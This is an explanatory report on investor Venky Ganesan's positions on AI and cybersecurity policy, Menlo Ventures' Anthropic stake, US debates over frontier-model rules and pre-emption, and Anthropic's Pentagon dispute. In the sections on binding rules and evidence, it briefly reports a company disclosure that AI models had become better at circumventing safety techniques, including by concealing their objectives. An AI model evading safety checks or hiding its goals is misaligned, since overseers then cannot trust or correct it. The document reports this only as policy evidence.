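# Venky Ganesan's views on AI regulation and government policy

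## Ganesan, Menlo Ventures and the disputes over AI rules

Venky Ganesan is a partner at Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and a former chair of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents US venture investors in Washington. Venture firms pool money from institutions such as university endowments and buy shares in young companies. Ganesan has spent much of his career on computer security companies, and he testified to the Senate on AI and cybersecurity in 2017. Menlo also holds a stake worth more than $20 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, so the firm has a financial interest in the AI policies he comments on.

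### Career and the NVCA

According to Menlo Ventures' profile of him, Ganesan studied mathematics and economics at Reed College and engineering at the California Institute of Technology. He began his career as a program manager at Microsoft and also worked at the consultancy McKinsey. He then co-founded Trigo Technologies, which sold software for managing product information. IBM bought Trigo in 2004 (The Next Web, 2013).

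His investing career overlapped with Trigo. He spent nearly 15 years at Globespan Capital Partners, a venture firm whose investments included Trigo. Its 2007 investment in Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls and other network defences, is the most relevant to this report because security became his speciality. He also backed the property broker Redfin and oDesk, the freelance marketplace that later became Upwork.

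Menlo Ventures announced on 20 February 2013 that Ganesan was joining as a managing director. His investments there include BitSight, which rates how well companies manage security risk, and Abnormal AI, which detects malicious email. In 2025 he invested in Aurascape, which sells security tools for companies adopting AI. According to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026), his colleague Matt Murphy led the Anthropic deal, while Ganesan and another partner, Rama Sekhar, are central to the firm's work in cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. Ganesan also sits on the Board of Overseers of the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford University.

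Ganesan was already on the NVCA's board when he moved to Menlo, and he later became its chair. The NVCA is a trade association that lobbies Congress and federal agencies for venture firms on matters such as taxes on investment profits, visas for company founders and rules for selling shares. Paid staff do the daily work, and the chair, a practising investor, leads the board. Members' interests diverge on AI, since some own shares in the leading developers and others in start-ups that hope to displace them. When the chair speaks in that role, he gives the association's position, which may not match his own. Statements Ganesan made as chair are therefore weaker evidence of his personal opinion than interviews he gave under his own name.

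### Menlo's stake in Anthropic

Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had neither a product nor revenue. A year later, Menlo led Anthropic's $750 million Series D funding round, which valued the company at $18.4 billion. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) reports that about $500 million went through a special-purpose vehicle, an entity that pools outside money for a single deal, and the other $250 million came from Menlo's own fund and from insiders at the firm. Shawn Carolan, a managing partner at Menlo, has called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment". Menlo has joined every round since, and by June 2026 it had invested roughly $1 billion in total.

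The two companies have a second financial tie through the Anthology Fund, which they launched in July 2024 with an initial $100 million to back start-ups that build on Anthropic's technology. The fund has since invested about $250 million in more than 60 companies.

On 23 June 2026 Menlo announced that it had raised $3 billion, the most in its 50 years. Its Anthropic stake was then worth about $14 billion, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The $3 billion is separate from that stake. It came from investors in two new funds and will go into other companies, although Menlo's success with Anthropic was plainly the main argument for investing in the funds.

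The June figure is out of date. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, cited a CNBC report that put Menlo's stake at about $25 billion at that price. Seyfferth (2026), in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*, relayed a slightly lower Reuters estimate of more than $20 billion, for about 1.5% of the company. The June figure also works out at about 1.5%, so most of the increase since then reflects Anthropic's higher valuation rather than a larger stake.

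At a value of $25 billion, Menlo's holding gains or loses $250 million with each 1% move in Anthropic's share price. Much of any gain belongs to the firm's clients. Murphy told CNBC that the job was to "get dollars back into foundations and endowments", and said that Menlo had returned more than $1 billion to each of more than five investors. But venture firms' partners usually keep part of the profit, often around a fifth, and a success this large makes the next fund easier to raise. The published figures are for the firm, not for Ganesan personally. He still has a conflict of interest whenever he discusses AI policy, because his firm stands to gain or lose from the outcome, though it is much less obvious which outcome would suit it best.

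### How rules could move the value of the stake

Compliance takes money and, more importantly, time. A developer earns nothing from a model during required testing and while waiting for approval. China, for example, has since 2023 required developers to register generative AI models and test them extensively before public release. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) wrote that some companies waited several months for permission, while others saw the requirements and turned to industrial applications instead.

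Those departures left the remaining companies with fewer competitors. A costly rule can raise the value of a firm that has to obey it in the same way, because Anthropic can pay for a compliance department and a new laboratory with thirty employees may not be able to. Critics of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they exist to restrain. How much a rule protects established firms depends on where it begins to apply. If it covers only the most advanced models, a small company has no obligations under it until it is close to competing with the leaders, and then it must meet every requirement at once.

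Besides its investment in Anthropic, Menlo has set aside $50 million for new research laboratories, including Flapping Airplanes. Rules that kept newcomers out would protect the firm's largest holding and hurt some of its smallest, though the $50 million is tiny next to its $25 billion Anthropic stake. Aurascape, a company in Ganesan's own portfolio, would probably gain customers if the law required companies to control how their staff use AI.

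Government can also affect the stake as a buyer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work, and Anthropic sued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 26 October,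 when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders. The prospectus warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, so the damage may extend well beyond defence contracts.

Anthropic warned investors of other possible trouble of this sort, including investigations, selective application of rules and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Officials could do any of this without a new law, and investors would find the risk hard to price because it depends on how officials choose to use their existing powers. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming, and that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect"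 on research. A shareholder who accepts that argument might prefer a demanding law to having no law and facing an angry administration.

### Binding rules for frontier developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One dispute in Washington is whether the companies that build them should have legal duties to prevent disasters, or whether voluntary commitments are enough.

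The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary programme in which government agencies can test powerful new models thirty days before release, if the developer agrees. People who want binding rules object that a developer under commercial pressure can withdraw its agreement just when testing matters most. They can cite Anthropic's own prospectus, in which the company disclosed that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline. It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to the argument for prevention, because the threat of damages deters a company poorly if they would exceed anything it could pay. These disclosures should be discounted somewhat, because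 lawyers write them to protect a company from later lawsuits and tend to leave nothing out, although few industries volunteer risks like these.

Opponents reply that officials know less about the technology than developers do, that a test written into law soon becomes outdated, and that delay also does harm. Sheehan, who favours some regulation, accepts that many proposals would create a lot of paperwork for companies without reducing risk. He is less worried about expertise, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already employs skilled staff who have tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

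The most far-reaching current proposal is a Senate draft whose terms Reuters obtained from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models. The negotiators are Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar insists that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not settled how much power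 the government would have or who would run the tests, and by 14 September they had published no text.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, a step lawyers call federal pre-emption. States have moved faster than Congress. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

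Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model reaches every state at once, so a developer would in practice have to meet either the strictest state's rule or fifty different ones. They add that small companies can least afford the lawyers. Defenders of state laws argue that if Congress removes the existing rules and replaces them with weak ones, or with none, the public will have less protection than before. Compromise is possible, and much of the negotiation is over how strong the federal standard must be before states give up their own rules and how long they give them up for.

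A House draft of 4 June 2026 is a bargain of that kind, sponsored by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording clearly covers a state law on how a company tests a model in training, but may not cover one on how an employer or a hospital uses AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Neither the House draft nor the Senate one displaces any state law unless Congress passes it.

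### Competition with China

Competition with China comes up in both of the other disputes. The usual argument is that any rule that slows American developers gives Chinese ones an advantage. This argument has already changed policy once. Two weeks before the June executive order, Trump was due to sign an earlier version with a testing period of ninety days instead of thirty. He cancelled hours before the ceremony and told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

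Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the facts contradict the argument. For four years China has had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world, and in that time its companies have largely caught up with American ones. The 2023 rule requires developers to test their models on thousands of questions about sensitive political and social topics, and a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Sheehan attributes the Chinese companies' progress far more to capital, research talent and computing power than to policy. He also notes that Beijing issued narrow rules and revised them quickly instead of writing one comprehensive law.

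This is good evidence that heavy regulation and rapid progress can coexist. It is weaker evidence that regulation does not hinder AI development, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without it, and Sheehan's own account includes delays and companies that gave up. The Chinese tests also check a model's output, whereas a power to hold back a model because it is too capable, as in the Senate draft, would affect the products that determine who is ahead.

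Washington has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the limits since then. Supporters regard computing power as the main American advantage, and Sheehan agrees that US companies have far more of it than their Chinese peers. Opponents answer that the controls cost American chipmakers revenue and give Chinese companies a reason to build replacements. A person's view of chip controls cannot be inferred from their view of domestic rules, because someone who opposes mandatory testing for fear of losing to China may support the controls for the same reason.

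## Ganesan's 2017 Senate testimony on AI and cybersecurity

On 22 March 2017 Ganesan testified before the Senate Commerce Committee about what the government should do to improve computer security. He discussed AI as a tool that might help attackers or defenders. He neither proposed nor opposed rules for the companies that build AI models.

### The hearing

In *Hearing Scheduled to Explore Intersection of Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies* (2017), the committee said it wanted to examine how AI, blockchain, quantum computing and the internet of things (everyday devices with an internet connection) might create new weaknesses or new defences. Ganesan appeared with Caleb Barlow of IBM Security, Steve Grobman of Intel Security, Malcolm Harkins of the security company Cylance, and Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff. John Thune chaired the hearing, and Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar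 attended. The same three senators were negotiating the draft AI bill in September 2026.

Ganesan told the committee he was speaking as chair of the NVCA, but his recommendations can also be read as his own opinions. He introduced them as those of "an experienced investor in cybersecurity and a concerned citizen", and a day later he repeated them under his own name in *How Can America Win the Cyber War?* (2017), on the website of his firm, Menlo Ventures.

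The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018), also contains his replies to senators, some given at the hearing and some written afterwards. The written replies matter most for his views on regulation, because in them he accepted much more compulsion than he had at the hearing.

### AI for attackers and defenders

In his prepared statement, *Statement of Venky Ganesan* (2017), Ganesan credited recent progress in AI to cheap cloud computing, better machine learning techniques and very large data sets. He wrote that AI did well on narrow problems such as chess and Go, but that no credible expert expected general-purpose AI before 2045. He advised senators to think of "Man plus Machine" instead of man against machine.

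Ganesan was most interested in using AI to sort the alerts that security software raises when it detects something suspicious. Large organisations receive far more of these than their staff can investigate. Barlow told the committee that an average security operations centre saw 200,000 events a day. Ganesan thought AI could handle the routine alerts and free experienced analysts for the serious ones. In 2016, 15 American companies applying AI to security raised $203 million, more than such companies had raised in the nine years from 2006 to 2014.

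Ganesan called the outlook for attackers "mixed". He wrote that nobody was close to a machine that could break into any system, though people could make some progress with machine learning. But he said most experts, whom he did not name, believed attackers had little incentive to invest in expensive AI research because getting someone to click a bad link or open an infected attachment worked so well. The National Venture Capital Association quoted this passage in its press release that day but left out the preceding sentence about progress with machine learning, which made its version a little more reassuring than his.

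Grobman gave the same committee a different account. Attackers who wanted to trick people by email had always had to choose between sending many crude messages and writing a few convincing ones by hand. He wrote that AI removed the need to choose because it could use each victim's social media posts to write tailored messages in bulk. Attackers could also train a model on their past successes to pick the most promising targets, which he told Cruz was already starting to happen.

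Grobman had the better argument. Ganesan treated AI as an expensive alternative to exploiting human error. But if AI makes deception cheaper and more convincing, attackers who already succeed by deceiving people have a reason to use it.

### Attackers' incentives in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers use software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Developers made the software for security testers, but criminals combine it with cheap open models or with better ones they buy access to from illegal resellers.

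The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Eric Loui, an analyst there, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database.

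Attackers clearly have an incentive to use AI now. Ganesan's literal claim, that they had little reason to pay for expensive research, has proved more accurate, because AI companies and security testers did that work and attackers obtained the results for very little money. He wrongly assumed that the cost of developing the technology would also keep attackers from using it.

Ganesan was describing 2017, not making a forecast, and the change is recent. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding many more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

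The easiest way into a network may have changed too. Ganesan's reasoning depended on people being so easy to fool that attackers needed no better method. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. When a thorough search of a company's systems takes so little time, an attacker has less need to fool its employees.

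Ganesan's hopes for defenders have had mixed results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official who wrote the November warning with two others, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. But Chismon's doubts were about systems that defend a network on their own, and Ganesan had proposed something more modest, with a person still handling the important alerts. The new attack tools are also noisy and fairly easy to detect. That helps defenders but gives them more alerts to sort, which is the job Ganesan wanted AI to do.

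### The five recommendations

Ganesan first asked the government to change how it buys technology. He wrote that its purchasing rules treated software as a fixed product, while modern security software runs in the cloud and changes continually. He wanted the committee to press the agencies it oversees to buy more from start-ups, and he wanted the Trump administration to review federal purchasing as a whole.

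Ganesan was more specific in a written reply to Senator Jerry Moran, where he proposed a modified certification process for any company with revenue below $1 billion. Companies estimated that certification under FIPS, a set of federal computing standards, cost millions of dollars, and that approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, took more than two years. His proposal would have placed new duties on agencies, relaxed existing ones on suppliers, and opened a large market to the companies that venture firms own. Certification checks that a product is safe for the government to use, and Ganesan did not say which checks a smaller company could skip.

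His second recommendation was to set standards for cyber hygiene, meaning basic security practice such as installing updates and using strong authentication. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, already had a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for managing companies' risks. Ganesan wanted NIST to update it regularly and to write test guidelines so that buyers could compare security products objectively. He also wanted incentives for companies to follow good practice, but warned lawmakers to keep any measure limited in scope and not to interfere unduly in business. In the version for Menlo Ventures, he dropped that warning and added that an easy way to check an industry's hygiene was to look up its rating on BitSight, a company Menlo had funded.

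The events of 2026 support the advice itself. The NCSC said that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. Those events give less support to voluntary standards, because many organisations had left known, fixable weaknesses open for years.

The third proposal was a legal framework for sharing information about attacks. The CIA and NSA knew a great deal about threats, Ganesan wrote, but had no safe and systematic way to pass it to civilian companies. Companies shared little with each other because they feared lawsuits if they disclosed a breach. He wanted a law that would allow more sharing but did not ask Congress to require it. Permission might not have achieved much. Grobman told the committee that everybody wants intelligence about threats but few have any reason to give theirs away, so he wanted the government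 to create incentives for sharing as well as remove barriers.

Fourth, Ganesan wanted the country to train a generation of "cyberwarriors". His model was Talpiot, an Israeli programme that he said identified teenagers with a talent for computing and steered them towards security careers. He said the United States could set up an academy like the Naval Academy to recruit and train such people. For more ordinary jobs, he suggested incentives for community colleges to offer courses of 12 to 18 months, since a security analyst did not need a four-year degree. The government would pay for much of this, and enrolment would be voluntary.

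Ganesan made most of his argument about regulation in his last recommendation, cyberinsurance. A serious breach could cost more than any single company could bear, so he wanted a large insurance market in which companies pooled the risk. He also expected insurance to improve security. He told Senator Brian Schatz that an insurer would ask whether a customer followed the NIST framework and set the premium accordingly. A careless company would pay more each year until it improved, and insurers could change their questions faster than Congress could change a law.

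This depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, and Grobman thought they could not yet do so, at least for connected devices. Pooling also works best when losses are independent, but an attacker with cheap AI can quickly try the same weakness on thousands of companies. Ganesan compared cyberattacks with earthquakes and hurricanes, which are hard to insure for much the same reason, because the claims arrive together.

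### Regulation and liability

At the hearing, Ganesan opposed what Senator Jim Inhofe called "hard regulations". He said security changed so fast that a detailed rule would leave companies "fighting the last war". He preferred guidelines, flexibility and market forces. In a written reply to Thune, he agreed that policy in the emerging fields should stay voluntary and avoid mandatory compliance measures.

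Ganesan was wary even of a voluntary scheme. Senator Edward Markey described a bill that would let manufacturers display a security rating of one to five stars for their devices. Ganesan answered that well-meant regulation often burdened small companies that could not afford expensive lawyers. When Markey pointed out that nobody would have to take part, Ganesan said he still found market-driven initiatives better. Markey replied that the market had done nothing despite having years to act.

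Markey could have cited Ganesan's own prepared statement in support. It said that consumers knew too little about the risks to demand secure devices, that the devices had no well-established security certification, and that manufacturers had often failed to invest in security as a result. A label is an obvious remedy. A few minutes later, Ganesan recommended BitSight's private ratings to Senator Deb Fischer and told her that his firm, Menlo, had funded the company. There is a respectable case for private ratings, which can change quickly and have to earn buyers' trust, but recommending them also suited Menlo.

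Senator Richard Blumenthal then asked whether an insecure device should count as a defective product, subject to recall like a dangerous toy. Ganesan objected that hackers could still use webcams in Singapore to attack American companies, so a domestic rule would burden American manufacturers without solving the problem.

His written replies, also in the Senate Commerce Committee record, are tougher. Markey asked whether companies selling connected devices to the government should be financially responsible for a breach. Ganesan said the government should require them to participate in the NIST framework, provide a warranty obliging them to keep their products updated, and carry a minimum amount of cyberinsurance. He wanted incentives for manufacturers in general to do the same. He went further in his reply to Senator Tammy Duckworth, proposing minimum security standards for critical infrastructure,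 such as power grids and dams, and compulsory insurance and NIST participation for all vendors supplying that infrastructure.

Barlow of IBM and Grobman of Intel also answered Markey's question, and both opposed compulsory insurance. Barlow wrote that it would increase the price of products. One of Grobman's reasons was that start-ups would have to raise extra money just to enter the market. Ganesan had made much the same complaint about Markey's voluntary stars, but on insurance he was more willing than either of them to impose a cost on small companies.

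His replies to Thune and Duckworth are hard to reconcile completely. He may have made an exception for critical infrastructure, which he told Thune was his biggest fear because it "can only be protected at the government level". A less likely explanation is that he thought government should make companies carry insurance and leave insurers to decide what good security required. That would explain the insurance mandate, but not the minimum standards or the compulsory use of a framework he had praised for being voluntary.

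Ganesan's testimony doesn't establish what he thought about regulating AI developers. Thune included AI among the emerging fields he asked about, so Ganesan's support for a voluntary approach extended to AI in a sense. But the question was about protecting computer systems from intruders, not whether a company should have to test a powerful model before releasing it. Opponents of required testing could cite his point that fixed rules go out of date, and supporters could cite his readiness to impose requirements where a failure would endanger the whole country.

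### China

Ganesan mentioned China only briefly, naming it with Israel and Russia as a country that trained cyberwarriors with whom the United States had to compete. In his prepared statement he also warned that quantum computers could break much of the commonly used encryption. NIST estimated that building one large enough would take 15 years, $1 billion and as much electricity as a small nuclear power plant produces. He thought this was beyond any private company but possible for China or Russia, and that losing the race could leave the United States at "a severe strategic disadvantage". Even so, he considered other security problems more urgent.

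When Cruz asked about AI, Ganesan said that Facebook and Google were spending millions of dollars to hire the best researchers. He wanted the United States to attract such people from around the world to its universities, then make sure they could stay and start companies. Rosenbach told the committee about China's investment in AI, but Ganesan did not discuss Chinese AI companies or restrictions on selling them technology.

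## Ganesan's later interviews and articles, compared with Anthropic and other investors

Ganesan's traceable public remarks since 2023 are about investing in AI companies. None addresses binding rules for frontier developers, the choice between federal and state law, or competition with China. Anthropic has taken a public position on all three.

Ganesan's most recent remarks date from June 2026, when Menlo announced $3 billion in new funds. The Next Web quoted him on 24 June without saying who had interviewed him. On fears of an AI bubble, he said, "That's a natural part of any technology cycle." He added that Menlo's defence was to limit the size of its funds and concentrate on the best companies it could find. The funds are small next to the more than $15 billion that Andreessen Horowitz, a rival venture firm, raised early in the year. But concentration is an odd defence against a bubble,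 because it makes the loss larger if the chosen company falls. Ganesan also said that "strong portfolios attract strong founders", meaning that a firm's successful investments help it win the next deal.

An undated Menlo Ventures post welcoming a new colleague, Matt Kraning, carries Ganesan's author biography and describes the firm as "all in on AI". In 2017 he told the Senate that no credible expert expected general-purpose AI before 2045. His firm's investments have shifted considerably toward AI since then, but neither the post nor the June remarks address what government should do.

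### Binding rules for frontier developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and outlined legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block training runs it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

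This plan would intervene earlier than the main alternatives. The Senate draft's blocking power and the June executive order's voluntary tests both apply shortly before a model's release. A company can do a lot with a model before then, including using it to develop a successor. If each model speeds up work on the next, a developer could build several generations before outsiders had properly examined the first. The waiting period would give outsiders time to examine it.

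The wait might burden a developer less than it first appears, since it restricts one use of a model and the company could in principle sell the model to customers in the meantime. But it would be hard to enforce, because engineers use the same AI tools for routine programming and for research on new models, and an inspector would have to tell the two apart. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the laboratories, where they can see how staff use a model.

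David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would help Anthropic at its rivals' expense. But the charge could still be partly right, because all four men run established AI companies that might benefit together if newcomers found it harder to catch up.

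The strength of Sacks's case depends on what a new model must be "much stronger" than. If the wait applied only to models stronger than any already in use, it would mostly restrain the leaders. His case would be stronger if the wait applied whenever a company's new model was much better than its last one, because it would then also hold back a smaller laboratory that was catching up quickly.

Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was using fear to win rules that suited it. Amodei replied that month in a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the accusation where small companies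 in general are concerned. The point about customers is weaker. Anthropic earns revenue from start-ups that build products on Claude and could want them to flourish, but it could still benefit from rules that hindered start-ups training competing models, which take revenue away from it.

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made a different argument against early regulation. He wanted lawmakers to act on evidence instead of fear of extinction. In a 2024 Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, he welcomed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto that September of a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

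The disagreement is over how much evidence to require before regulating, and of what kind. Legislators who wait for a catastrophe will have strong evidence but will have failed to prevent it, while acting on speculation may burden useful work for no benefit. Test results are stronger evidence than speculation but weaker than a catastrophe, and there are many more of them than in 2024. Anthropic has told shareholders that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Someone who accepted Casado's principle in 2024 could support tougher rules today without abandoning it.

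Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado said he was biased as an investor and should not drive the debate. Casado's commentary appeared four days later. An investor's bias is a reason to check an argument carefully rather than reject it, and the same applies to anything Ganesan might say about rules that affect Anthropic.

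### Federal or state action

Anthropic has favoured a single federal standard but has opposed attempts to remove state laws before one exists. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill that September. In his October statement, Amodei said a uniform federal approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws.

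*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been clashing with the Trump administration since May 2025 over several issues, including state regulation. Both sides could say they wanted one national policy. The administration's critics feared that policy would mainly stop states from regulating AI, whereas Anthropic wanted Congress to put duties on developers first.

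Those statements predate the two drafts now in Congress, which would combine pre-emption with federal duties. That combination answers the objection to banning state rules without replacing them. But the federal duties might be weaker than the state duties they displaced, so someone who holds Anthropic's 2025 position would need to compare their strength.

A national standard would also suit Anthropic commercially, since it would have one set of rules to follow. Its support for the California bill is therefore better evidence of its views, because it accepted a state law while still asking for a federal one.

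### Competition with China

Anthropic supports strict export controls on advanced AI chips. Amodei defended them in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that performed well and cost relatively little to train, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. He argued that cheaper training leads companies to spend more, because each dollar buys a more capable model. The most powerful systems would still need millions of chips, he wrote, so limiting China's supply would matter more as the technology advanced.

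In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling its services to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies were based. It gave up revenue to do so, which makes its stated concern more credible. Chip controls, by contrast, cost Anthropic little directly and slow some of its competitors.

Export controls and Amodei's domestic proposals complement each other. A delay of two or three months is acceptable if Chinese developers are a year behind, but much harder to defend if they are three months behind. Controls that preserved a longer lead would make the delay safer. But the lead is hard to measure, and a waiting period fixed in law would be hard to adjust if the lead shrank.

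J.D. Russell, who runs the investment firm Alpha Funds and is one of Anthropic's smaller investors, has applied the argument about foreign rivals to military AI. He respected the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but said that "adversaries to the U.S. are pursuing those capabilities with far fewer constraints". Mathews (2026) quoted him in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Albergotti drew nearly the opposite lesson from the rivalry, writing that destroying Anthropic would not help the United States stay ahead of China and would probably damage national security.

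### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon dispute

Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The military had used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran. In negotiations over a longer contract, Anthropic asked to explicitly exclude autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans.

Defence officials told Anthropic that the exclusions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that Amodei disagreed, arguing that AI was not yet good enough to control weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. If the uses had been clearly illegal, the exclusions would have restricted the Pentagon very little. The underlying disagreement was over whether a supplier could impose limits beyond those in the law.

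The talks failed on Friday 27 February. Trump's order against the company followed, giving the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, he added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went well beyond what a designation requires. Taken literally, it would have stopped Nvidia, for example, which supplies the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

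Hours later OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. His account suggests the Pentagon could accept some written limits, but it doesn't show that OpenAI obtained what Anthropic had asked for, since a contract that repeats existing law gives the supplier no extra power to refuse.

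By then Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, about half of it in the previous month. Its biggest backers stayed quiet in public. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, two people who had heard about the meeting told Albergotti. One investor told him that speaking out might inflame the dispute while a settlement was still possible. Another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

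Given those two explanations, an investor's silence is poor evidence of what they thought. Backers who fully supported Amodei had reason to keep quiet, and so did backers who wanted him to give in. Albergotti found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Silicon Valley, including people who disagreed with Anthropic, thought a company should be free to set its contract terms without fear of punishment, though they seem to have been much less willing to say this to the Pentagon.

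Two large investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted others to look for a solution. Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital defended it in an Italian newsletter, calling Amodei a kind of champion of ethics. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the publicity to help the company on balance, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not.

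None of the investors could easily claim that Amodei had surprised them. Another investor, who asked not to be named, remembered a 2023 dinner at which Amodei became visibly frightened as he talked about the dangers of AI. Amodei was then raising the round that Menlo later led.

The investors also disagreed about the likely damage. The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Russell dismissed it as "really just one contract". The larger danger was that every company supplying the military might have to stop using Claude. The State and Treasury departments had already said they would stop using it.

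Anthropic's valuation rose in 2026 despite the dispute, which some shareholders had expected to ruin their investment. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, shortly before the talks broke down, and at $965 billion in May. Its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, reached about $81 billion in October, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). Such growth could hide substantial lost sales, and when the company went public, the courts had still not finally settled whether the designation was lawful.

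Investors' influence over Anthropic varied greatly. When the company went public in November, Amazon and Google together owned about 28.4% of it. Lightspeed, the largest purely financial investor, owned just over 2%, and Menlo owned nearly 1.5%. The only investor on Anthropic's board was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which had led an earlier funding round. Menlo could lobby the company in private, as any large shareholder can, but it had no board vote on how Anthropic dealt with the government.

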